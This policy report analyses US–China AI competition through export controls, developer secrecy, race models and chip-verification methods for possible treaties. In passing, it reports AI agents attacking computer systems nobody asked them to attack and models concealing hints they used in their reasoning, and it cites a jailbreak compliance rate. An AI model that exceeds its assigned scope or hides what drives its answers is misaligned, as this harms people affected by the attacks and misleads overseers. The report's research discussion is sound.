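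Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so a country that relies on them replaces some dependence on Washington with dependence on Beijing, which could stop future releases. Governments should therefore keep their own copies of the weights, as Woodward and Rogoyski recommend, rather than rely on a hosting service. Running a model on domestic servers also keeps users' data away from the Chinese developer, but the model could still have hidden flaws.

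The United States could interfere with this strategy too. In July, after reports that Washington might restrict Chinese open-weight models, companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Mistral argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Even without such restrictions, a Brazilian agency that wants to run Kimi on new Nvidia chips now needs those chips to clear the American licensing system.

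#### Negotiating guaranteed access

The United Arab Emirates negotiated an agreement with the United States for a five-gigawatt AI campus by accepting American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. Malaysia has ruled out some conditions of this kind, so it may get less access to American AI technology.

US promises to other countries may not last. The Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, which gave close allies easier terms, within four months. Its June 2026 order on Anthropic's models initially made no exception for allies, and when the government relaxed the order two weeks later, Mythos 5 went mainly to approved American institutions.

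Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made civilian GPS signals less accurate until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, even though it had been allied with the United States for decades. But an AI version of Galileo would need to be replaced far more often, because an AI model falls behind within months, while navigation satellites can work for more than a decade.

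More useful guarantees would include published criteria for restrictions, advance notice, and exceptions for allied security agencies and operators of essential services. The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan have the best chance of getting them because the United States needs their chip industries. American developers also have a commercial reason to support these guarantees because they earn a growing share of their revenue abroad.

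For most countries, combining negotiation with open-weight models looks like the best value. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that important organizations use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different countries, and keep an open-weight model on domestic hardware as a backup. These organizations should also practice switching to the backup. A hospital that has done this could keep working with a weaker model the day it loses its American one, while a national frontier program might still need years to produce a replacement.

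## What does secrecy protect, and what does it cost research?

American developers publish much less about their best models than they did in 2020. Keeping a method secret usually delays rivals by months rather than years. Secrecy probably hinders other rich American laboratories more than Chinese ones, which lack the chips to make full use of the hidden methods. Much of the harm falls on outside researchers, who can't check companies' claims or study how the strongest models reason.

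### How much do developers still publish?

In its May 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI gave the model's size, the mix of text it learned from and the number of operations its training took. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, it withheld all three, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in 2017, but by April 2025 Google DeepMind was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months, according to the Financial Times.

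Chinese developers of open-weight models still publish much of what OpenAI stopped publishing. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives the model's size, design and the amount of text it trained on. It also describes the later training stages, in which DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate all of them.

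| Model | Size | Training text | Training compute | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion weights | 300 billion tokens | 0.31 trillion trillion operations | Closed |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Secret | Secret | Secret | Closed |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion weights, 49 billion used per token | 33 trillion tokens | About 9.7 trillion trillion operations, calculated below | Open |

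Outsiders can work out the last compute figure with a standard rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, this gives 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 9.7 trillion trillion, not counting later training stages. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this calculation for GPT-5, which is why Epoch AI's estimate for that model is so rough.

Companies that publish their models' weights and methods are not as open about everything else. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure, from data sources to policies on misuse. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta, three of the most influential open-weight developers, averaged about 30 points. The averages in the index imply an average of about 40 for Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. More than a third of the points are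 for disclosing what happens after release, such as who uses a model and how the company handles incidents, and publishing the weights earns few of those.

The average score for all companies fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Some of that fall occurred because Wan and colleagues replaced many of the index's questions. They also had to collect the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, whereas every company in the 2024 edition had submitted its own report. But some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute in 2024 and withheld it a year later. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI had the two highest scores in 2023 and the two lowest in 2025.

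### Will Chinese developers stay open?

Chinese developers still publish very strong models. Moonshot released the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), from the state-run People's Daily Online, praises it as the world's largest open model and acknowledges that "open source" in AI mostly means open weights.

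Chinese companies' terms for sharing their models are getting stricter, however. Moonshot shared technical details of Kimi K3 in July but required large commercial users to buy a license, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (2026). It had also stopped accepting new users because it was short of computing power. A license lets Moonshot earn money from customers who run the model on their own chips, and it makes little difference to academics. Alibaba publishes most of its models but has gone further than Moonshot by keeping its best ones closed since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

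The Chinese government could stop the country's AI companies from releasing their models openly, even if the companies want to continue. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes meetings in June and July between officials and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Officials discussed limiting foreigners' access to the most advanced models, both closed and open. One source said they also discussed making leaks of AI technology an offense under the national security law. In May, Chinese legal experts had proposed a tiered system that would let developers publish basic tools after a simple filing but bar them from releasing the most sensitive frontier models abroad.

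Moonshot's November release came several months after these meetings, so Beijing had not restricted China's strongest open models by then. But two sources said that any limits might apply only to future models, and foreign researchers who depend on Chinese weights have no say in the decision.

### How long does a secret last?

Laboratories learn from one another by studying rivals' papers and products, and through researchers who talk to friends at other companies or change jobs. California, where many of the leading laboratories are, doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Often the most useful thing a laboratory learns is that an approach works at all. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory has succeeded, others put serious effort into a problem they might have considered hopeless.

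| Result | What the developer disclosed at first | An early close match | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Size, data and compute | AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1, August 2021 | 15 months |
| AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | A broad outline of the design | RoseTTAFold, mid-2021 | 7 months |
| OpenAI's o1, September 2024 | Very little about its training | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months |

AlphaFold 2 is Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Before DeepMind had published the details, a small team of academics built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%. OpenAI's o1 was the first major reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem at length before it answers. Epoch AI has heard, only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced the idea within about two weeks of the announcement.

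In these three cases, rivals took longest to match the model whose developer had disclosed the most. That doesn't mean secrecy speeds up copying, because by 2024 far more companies had the money, chips and staff to follow OpenAI, and they had seen how valuable that was. Three cases can't prove much, but they suggest that the number of capable rivals matters more than what the leader publishes.

Keeping a method secret for even a few months can be valuable. In the simple model of the capability lag, effective compute grows tenfold each year, so a method that makes training three times as efficient would give a company a lead of almost six months (log 3 / log 10 = 0.48 years), but only until rivals have it too. A company can keep a method secret longer by not releasing anything that uses it, since rivals then don't know there is anything to look for. But until the company releases something,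 the method earns nothing from customers, though it may still help the company's own staff.

### Why does a laboratory with few chips gain less from others' ideas?

Epoch AI is skeptical that Chinese companies can make up for a lack of chips by copying American methods, though American officials often assume they can. Suppose an American laboratory has 100 units of compute and a Chinese one has 10, and both adopt a method that triples the value of each unit. They then have the equivalent of 300 and 30, so the gap is still tenfold. Copying narrows the gap only if it helps the laboratory with less compute more.

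Copying a leader's ideas may not be enough to catch up. Some of the best ideas, including the transformer, save proportionally more compute in larger training runs, which favors developers with more compute. A copier also has to find out how to make an idea work, and companies such as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. The new training run might then take another three months. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the leader's would grow by almost 80% in that time.

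Ideas also flow in both directions. Researchers at American laboratories read DeepSeek's papers and can use its methods on far more chips. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic also earn more, about $350,000 a year compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for the cost of living, they still earn roughly twice as much.

Epoch AI admits that its evidence is limited and that a large enough breakthrough could be an exception. Copying also helps a small laboratory more than the tenfold example suggests, because a company that can run only ten large experiments benefits greatly from knowing which nine to skip. This may partly explain why Chinese models stay months rather than years behind American ones. But if compute is the main thing holding Chinese developers back, secrecy about methods adds little to the chip controls. Secrecy matters more between companies such as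 OpenAI and Google, since either could immediately use the other's ideas at full scale.

### What can outsiders no longer study or check?

#### How models reason

OpenAI has hidden its models' full reasoning from customers since it released o1. It said it wanted to monitor the model's unpolished reasoning for signs of trouble, and that training the model to make that reasoning presentable might hide those signs. It also cited competitive advantage.

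Hiding a model's reasoning prevents outsiders from running some useful experiments. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic slipped hints into multiple-choice questions to see whether models would mention using them in their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The researchers could run this test because both models showed their full reasoning. An outsider can't run it properly on a model that shows only a summary, because the summary might leave out a hint that the original reasoning mentioned.

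#### Training on a model's answers

OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' answers to develop competing models, and Anthropic has a similar rule. A university group that wants to train an open model and publish it can't easily tell whether it counts as a competitor. Many Chinese models have licenses that allow people to train other models on their answers, and DeepSeek's license for R1 explicitly allows this practice, known as distillation.

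American developers therefore sometimes learn from Chinese models instead. The American company Thinking Machines trained its own base model, Inkling, but started the fine-tuning with data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to *America's Open-Model Paradox* by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. Sequoia also reports that Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 69% of new adaptations of open models in February 2026, up from 1% in January 2024. American companies' terms explain only part of Qwen's popularity, because Qwen is also good, free and available in many sizes.

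Sequoia wants American developers to sell limited training rights to approved companies in the United States and allied countries. The rights might cover slightly older models and exclude dangerous subjects. Sequoia invests in startups that would benefit, but the rights would also help universities that could afford them.

#### Repeating earlier work

Developers can withdraw a closed model that researchers rely on. In March 2023, OpenAI gave customers three days' notice that it would shut off Codex, a programming model that about 100 academic papers had used. After complaints, it kept the model available to researchers. Researchers using an open-weight model would have had their own copies.

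Secrecy about training data also makes it hard to check whether a model was trained on the test questions. If it was, it may simply remember the answers. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses this overlap between training and test data. Open weights don't solve the problem, because they don't include the training data. Sequoia points out that open weights can't rule out hidden behavior either.

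#### How fast AI is speeding up AI research

In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, unusually deep access to its internal data. METR wanted to know how much Anthropic's models were speeding up the company's own research. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

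Readers can check only part of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers." Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. This is a serious loss because whether the speed-up will continue depends largely on those bottlenecks.

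Mowshowitz says that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. That argument fails once data on unreleased models is included. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

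This arrangement is much better than complete secrecy. METR could publish its overall conclusions, report that there were redactions and describe the ones that mattered. But other researchers can't test how METR interpreted the redacted evidence, and METR admits that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as necessary to get a report at all, and suggests that Congress demand the full version.

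#### Where the chips are

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiles public data on about 500 large AI systems, which it estimates cover only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity. The researchers say Chinese owners "may have become more secretive", though this doesn't seem to have affected how many systems the researchers found. An owner has a reason to stay silent if naming its chips would raise questions about how it got them.

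Some of this secrecy is older than the 2022 chip controls. By 2021, China reportedly had two of the world's fastest supercomputers, but their operators did not enter them in the Top500, the best-known international ranking. The United States had already put several Chinese supercomputing centers on the Entity List. American companies can be just as secretive. Pilz and colleagues had trouble counting Google's own AI chips because the company says little about where it uses them.

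### Are American and Chinese scientists working together less?

Joint research between American and Chinese institutions has leveled off. According to Stanford University's AI Index, they collaborated on about four times as many AI papers in 2021 as in 2010, but the number grew by only 2.1% in 2021, the slowest rate of that period. WIRED counted 134 joint papers at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, in 2024 and 141 in 2025. Their share of all papers there fell slightly because the conference grew.

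| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Joint US–China papers at NeurIPS | 3.0% in 2024 | 2.7% in 2025 |
| Chinese students at US universities, all subjects | 372,532 in 2019–20 | 265,919 in 2024–25 |
| Top AI researchers who work in the United States | 59% in 2019 | 42% in 2022 |
| Top AI researchers who work in China | 11% in 2019 | 28% in 2022 |

The last two rows come from the think tank MacroPolo, which studied researchers whose papers were accepted at NeurIPS. China's share probably grew mainly because it trained more researchers and gave them good jobs, since those who had already moved to the United States mostly stayed. The Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. DeepSeek illustrates the growth in training and jobs within China,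 since more than half of the researchers behind its main papers had studied and worked only there, according to Stanford's Hoover Institution.

#### How much of this is due to AI controls?

Most of the pressure on scientific exchange began before October 2022 and had little to do with chips. In 2018, the Justice Department started the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that led to several failed prosecutions of academics. Departures of Chinese-born scientists from the United States rose by 75% after the initiative began, according to a Stanford summary of research by Yu Xie of Princeton and colleagues. In May 2020, President Trump barred graduate students and researchers with ties to China's military-civil fusion policy, and the State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas by that September. The pandemic then stopped most travel. Before the first chip rule, the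 number of joint AI papers had almost stopped growing and the number of Chinese students had already peaked.

Export controls sometimes affect research directly. In 2019, soon after the United States put Huawei on the Entity List, the engineering society IEEE barred Huawei's staff from reviewing papers for its journals. It reversed the ban within days, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules. The Entity List also includes leading Chinese engineering universities such as Beihang. An American professor can publish with a colleague there but may need a license to send equipment or unpublished technology. The June 2026 order went much further, barring even Anthropic's foreign employees from two of the company's models.

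Published research is mostly exempt from export controls, so the chip controls themselves probably explain little of the slowdown in joint papers. Their indirect effect is harder to measure, because a cautious university may refuse a partnership that the law allows. Governments have also started to treat AI separately from other research. When the United States and China renewed their 1979 agreement on scientific cooperation in December 2024, they limited it to basic research and left out AI.

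Visa delays affect conferences whatever their cause. NeurIPS added a second site in Mexico City in 2025, partly for researchers who couldn't get American visas. China also restricts travel and, according to a Straits Times headline, has extended its limits to top AI talent at private companies. Such limits make it harder for foreign employers to hire Chinese researchers, but they also keep those researchers from meeting foreign colleagues.

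### What does the case for secrecy cover?

Secrecy has two main justifications. A developer that spends billions of dollars on research needs time to earn the money back, and certain information would help criminals or hostile governments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) makes both points when explaining why the company relies on outside evaluators. It cites information about compute and training as examples of commercially sensitive information.

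| Information | Case for secrecy | What outsiders lose |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a closed model | Strong, because a thief gets the whole model | Study of the model's inner workings |
| New training methods | Strong for some months | Evidence about the pace of progress |
| Reasoning traces | Fairly strong, because copiers want them | Study of how models reason |
| Flaws that attackers could use | Strong until the developer fixes them | The chance to find related flaws |
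| Sources of training data | Mostly commercial and legal | Checks on whether models have seen test questions |
| Total training compute | Weak once a model is on sale | Reliable comparisons between developers |
| Overall results of safety tests | Weak | Independent judgment of the risks |

There is some reason to hide total compute. If a rival learns that a company built an excellent model with surprisingly little compute, it knows there is a better method to look for. But the rival can't learn the method from the number, and releasing a strong model already shows that such a model is possible.

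Anthropic's redactions are harder to judge. If AI-driven research could become dangerous, there is a safety reason not to teach other companies, especially less careful ones, how to speed it up. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and Anthropic decides what to remove. If a second independent group could see the unredacted report, it could check METR's reading of the evidence without giving anything to competitors. Vetted researchers could get full reasoning traces in a similar way.

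The case for keeping methods and software flaws secret weakens with time. Security researchers commonly give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Developers could treat training methods similarly and publish them after six months or a year, when most capable rivals have probably found something equivalent. Google DeepMind has already made one such delayed release, under pressure. In May 2024 it published a paper on AlphaFold 3 without the code, and more than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest. Six months later, the company released the code and let academics apply for the weights.

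## Do controls and secrecy help or hinder international cooperation on AI safety?

Export controls may let the leading country be more careful, but they also give its rival reasons to hide chips and distrust offers of restraint. Countries have managed this tension before. While the United States and its allies kept a technology embargo on the Soviet bloc, from about 1950 to 1994, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline and signed several treaties limiting nuclear weapons. The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026, and Washington tightened its chip controls that November.

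### What do race models predict?

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down:

score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's "enmity". At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

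Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 know that their capabilities are 1.5 and 1.2. If the stronger team chose a safety of 0.5, its score would be 1.0, and the weaker team could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2. The weaker team would do this, because a 20% chance of success is better than losing. The stronger team is secure only if it cuts its safety to 0.3, since the weaker team then can't beat it even with no precautions at all. The stronger team wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. In general:

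leader's safety = gap in capability / enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

This formula reflects both sides of the argument about export controls, because the leader can be more careful when its lead is larger or when there is less enmity. If controls doubled the lead from 0.3 to 0.6 but also doubled enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety would stay at 0.6.

The model's more surprising result is about information. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

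| Teams | µ | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |

Complete ignorance is safest because no team knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind. When teams know only their own capabilities, the weak ones take the most risk, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When teams know everyone's capabilities, even two strong teams will take risks if they are closely matched. But secrecy isn't always safer than openness. In the third row, where capability varies less and enmity is moderate, keeping capabilities private raises the risk from 42% to 56%.

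In the model, risk is lowest when developers don't know how close they are to powerful AI. That was a reasonable assumption in 2013, but governments can't bring about that situation now, because developers constantly test their own models and can compare them with their rivals' on public benchmarks. Governments can influence only how much developers know about each other, and the model gives no general answer on whether more or less of that knowledge is better.

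These results depend on several assumptions. One is that the winner takes everything and only the winner can cause a disaster. In reality, a Chinese developer in second place can publish the weights of a dangerous model. Another is that making AI safer always slows a team down, though customers may prefer a more reliable product. A third is that the teams choose only once, so they can't build trust or negotiate. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach.

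Later work changes some of these assumptions. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager modeled a race in which a team with a small lead sometimes loses. They found that sharing information about capabilities makes teams more reckless if it shows they are close and more careful if it shows they are far apart. The second effect was usually larger, so openness usually reduced the risk.

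In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom, who helped develop the 2013 model, wrote that openness about safety methods and goals was probably good. But he thought openness about source code, research and possibly capabilities could narrow the gap between competitors just as AI became very powerful. The leader might then lose the race if it used any safety method that took time. On this view, an American laboratory should publish how it tests for deception but keep secret how it trains its best model.

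### Does a lead make restraint possible?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants AI companies to slow down. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He proposed independent evaluators inside companies, coordinated limits among democracies and, where possible, coordination with authoritarian governments. In November, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the United States should seek safety coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls".

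These two positions are compatible if the United States can slow down only when China is slower too. Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper *2028* argues that a close race pushes companies to release models without enough testing and makes governments reluctant to regulate. It also argues that talks with China would be most productive if the United States had a large lead.

A lead gives developers only as much extra time as its own length. American developers with an eight-month lead could stop for eight months, or work at half speed for 16, before Chinese developers working at their usual pace caught up. Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent on making models safe could greatly reduce the danger, but on most measures Chinese models are only four to eight months behind.

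Anthropic believes that stricter chip controls and action against distillation could extend the lead to between 12 and 24 months. In the simple model of the capability lag, effective compute grows tenfold each year, so a 12-month lead requires ten times the rival's compute and a 24-month lead requires a hundred times. Rhodium Group's figures for the 2027 compute gap, 7x with a transactional policy and 12x with strict enforcement, would give leads of about 10 and 13 months. Strict enforcement would therefore add about three months. That is worth having, but a two-year lead would probably also require China to slow down voluntarily.

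This calculation may underestimate how long a pause could last. Chinese developers learn from American models, so they would probably slow down somewhat if American developers did. But they would have to do more of the research themselves, and they might get better at it.

#### What changes when AI improves AI?

The dispute over export controls is partly about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Rhodium Group describes it as a spectrum that runs from using AI to write code, which developers have done for years, to models that build their successors without human help, which are not yet possible but may be close. The two camps disagree about whether such models would give the leader a decisive advantage or bring gradual progress like that seen so far.

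Anthropic expects compute to matter more as this happens. More chips allow more experiments, which produce better methods and models, and those models can then run the next experiments. If this is right, a small lead in 2027 could become a very large one by 2030, so the United States has only a short time to use its advantage in chips.

Faster progress could also shorten a lead in calendar time. If effective compute grew a hundredfold each year instead of tenfold, a 12x compute gap would give a lead of six and a half months instead of 13. The leader would be just as far ahead in capability but would have half as long to test its models before a rival caught up. Self-improving AI therefore strengthens the case for a lead only if the leader benefits from it more than the rival does.

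### Why might denial make cooperation harder?

A country that believes self-improving AI will decide the race has strong reason to fear coming second. In the race model, this fear corresponds to high enmity. The belief that makes a lead so valuable to Washington should therefore also make Beijing less willing to accept an American lead. A promise to use the lead carefully may not help much, since Beijing can't be sure that a later American government would keep it.

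In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard also asks how China would react if the United States got the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. One possible answer comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to threaten sabotage, such as cyberattacks on training runs, against any rival that seems about to gain dominance. If they are right, a large lead could be more dangerous than a small one.

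The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* blames the controls partly on a zero-sum story in which whoever builds human-level AI first wins. Governments can act on that story even if it is wrong, and each new restriction gives the other side more evidence for it.

Jensen Huang makes a more practical objection, that tighter controls speed up China's self-reliance. Ansari cites a game-theory model by Yoon and colleagues that partly supports this. In the model, very strict controls can backfire by encouraging the rival to innovate, while lax ones allow persistent evasion. The best policy is somewhere between the two, but the model doesn't show whether today's controls are too strict or too lax.

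Chips give Washington leverage only if it is willing to sell them and China wants to buy them. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a "paucity of orders" from China for Nvidia's H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Because Beijing is holding back imports, H200s give Washington less leverage than the demand from Chinese companies suggests. Rented compute may give Washington more leverage than H200s, since Beijing objected when Washington restricted it.

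#### Is the lead too short to matter?

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues against giving up safety rules to stay ahead. He writes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so a country that weakens its rules to move faster trades lasting protection for a temporary advantage.

That is a strong argument against deregulation, but Amodei and Anthropic want to use the lead to make room for stricter rules. Abiri's evidence is still a problem for them, because if leads disappear within months, the United States must either keep tightening its controls or use its lead quickly.

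Anthropic also points to poor safety practices in China. Only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025, and a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are a good reason to want safety talks, but they don't show that a larger American lead would make Chinese developers more careful. A developer short of chips might spend even less of its compute on safety tests.

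### Could chip controls support an agreement?

An agreement to slow down would need some way to catch cheating. Frontier training takes thousands of chips, so inspectors could start by finding the chips and checking what they do. Ansari reviewed 20 hardware-based methods in April 2026 and found that those most useful for a treaty are the least developed:

| What inspectors would do | Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
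|---|---|---|---|
| Find large data centers | Power use, heat images and site visits | Available now | Power use alone can't distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation |
| Count chips | A registry that follows each chip from factory to disposal | Near term | It can't find chips that go missing |
| Locate chips | Response times to trusted servers | Near term | An operator can disconnect the chip |
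| Recognize training | Software that classifies what chips are doing | Available in cooperative data centers | Nobody has tested it systematically against deception |
| Measure training compute | Tamper-resistant counters inside chips | Needs research | Six to eight years or more until widespread use |
| Check how a developer trained a model | Saved snapshots that inspectors can retrace | Needs research | Unproven at the scale of frontier models |
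| Enforce limits | Licenses that expire inside the chip | Needs research | Few countries would accept American control |

#### Where is a chip?

Checking a chip's location is relatively cheap. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If the round trip from a server in Singapore takes five milliseconds or less, the chip can't be more than 750 kilometers away. For a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, the round trip would take at least 17 milliseconds. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

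The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require advanced AI chips to have features such as location checks before they are exported. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether this would damage trust in American technology. China's suspicions about the H20 in 2025 show that the worry is realistic. Such features could build trust if the US and Chinese governments agreed to them and could both inspect how they work.

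#### What is the chip doing?

Checking how an owner uses its chips is much harder. In one test, software recognized AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but no one was trying to deceive it. A developer could also make one large training run look like many smaller ones. BLOOM, an open model from 2022, took about 5.8 × 10^23 operations to train. In principle, its developers could have disguised this as 58 separate runs of 10^22 operations each.

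Counters inside the chips would be harder to fool. In one design, small security circuits give the chip a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip runs, and the chip stops when the allowance runs out. The circuits would take up less than 1% of an Nvidia H100, but they would be difficult to protect from an owner with physical access to the chip and plenty of time.

Ansari thinks chips don't need perfect protection against tampering. A government could break into a few chips in a laboratory, but breaking into thousands would be slow and expensive. It should be enough if tampering leaves marks that an inspector can find. Nuclear inspectors similarly rely on seals and cameras.

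Time is a bigger problem, because chipmakers might need between 18 months and four years to develop such counters and another four years to put them into widespread use. If they had started in April 2026, the counters would become common between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari expects chipmaking to stay concentrated enough to give governments this leverage until sometime between 2032 and 2036. Even then, the US government couldn't require the counters in chips that Huawei designs and SMIC makes.

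#### Could access be a reward for compliance?

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries that promise not to build nuclear weapons and accept inspections can get help with civilian nuclear power. A similar agreement on AI could let China buy or rent more American chips in return for limits on the largest training runs.

One proposal would require each chip to renew a digital license regularly, and the chip's performance would fall to 1% if the license expired. The United States could then stop a violation after the chips were sold, which export controls can't do. But China is unlikely to fill its data centers with hardware that the United States can disable. Ansari describes a version in which a group of governments would have to approve certain uses together, though nobody has worked out the details.

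Rented compute could serve the same purpose with existing technology. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, and can suspend accounts. An agreement could give Chinese developers access to American cloud services up to a fixed amount of training compute. The agreement wouldn't cover chips inside China, and Chinese companies would have to trust American competitors with sensitive information. But the agreement could start within months, and both sides could stop if it failed.

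#### How do smuggling and secrecy get in the way?

Every method of counting chips needs a reliable starting total, and smuggling has made it impossible to get one for now. If the 50,000 Megaspeed chips that Nvidia couldn't find at first were all H100s running in one place at 40% of their top speed, it could take them less than six weeks to match Epoch AI's rough estimate of the compute used to train GPT-5. If the count behind an agreement left out that many chips, a frontier training run could go undetected.

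Export controls also give owners a reason to hide chips. A Chinese company that declared smuggled servers to inspectors would be admitting how it got them, and could be put on the US Entity List. An agreement that relied on companies declaring their chips would probably need an amnesty for chips already in China, because otherwise the declared total would leave out smuggled ones from the start. American supporters of strict enforcement would dislike such an amnesty.

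Secrecy about models causes similar problems. Inspectors may need to see training records that a company regards as its most valuable secrets, and a government may not want foreigners in data centers that also serve its military. Secure hardware could in principle prove that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing anything else, but the versions Ansari reviewed didn't support work spread over many chips, which all frontier training requires.

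AI companies limit what even friendly evaluators can publish, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's report. A Chinese inspector would presumably see less, so any agreement in the next few years would have to rely on things outsiders can observe, such as buildings, power use and chip deliveries.

### What happened in 2026?

#### A dialogue and an incident channel

During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, the US and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The two sides will use the dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, but neither promised to limit anything. Another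 round is due in November.

The incident channel may be the more useful part. In his September essay, Amodei described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. If a similar swarm hit a Chinese hospital, Beijing might mistake it for an American cyberattack. A quick, credible explanation could prevent retaliation without requiring either side to reveal its training methods or give up any chips. But governments can report only the incidents they know about, so developers would have to tell them promptly.

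#### A new chip rule and a summit

The Commerce Department issued its rule on renting chips to Chinese companies on November 16. The rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The meeting went ahead amicably, but Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that large disagreements over AI chips and export controls remained.

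The US and Chinese leaders agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details. He said they had discussed superintelligence without going into how to define it. The lack of a definition would make rules for it difficult to write.

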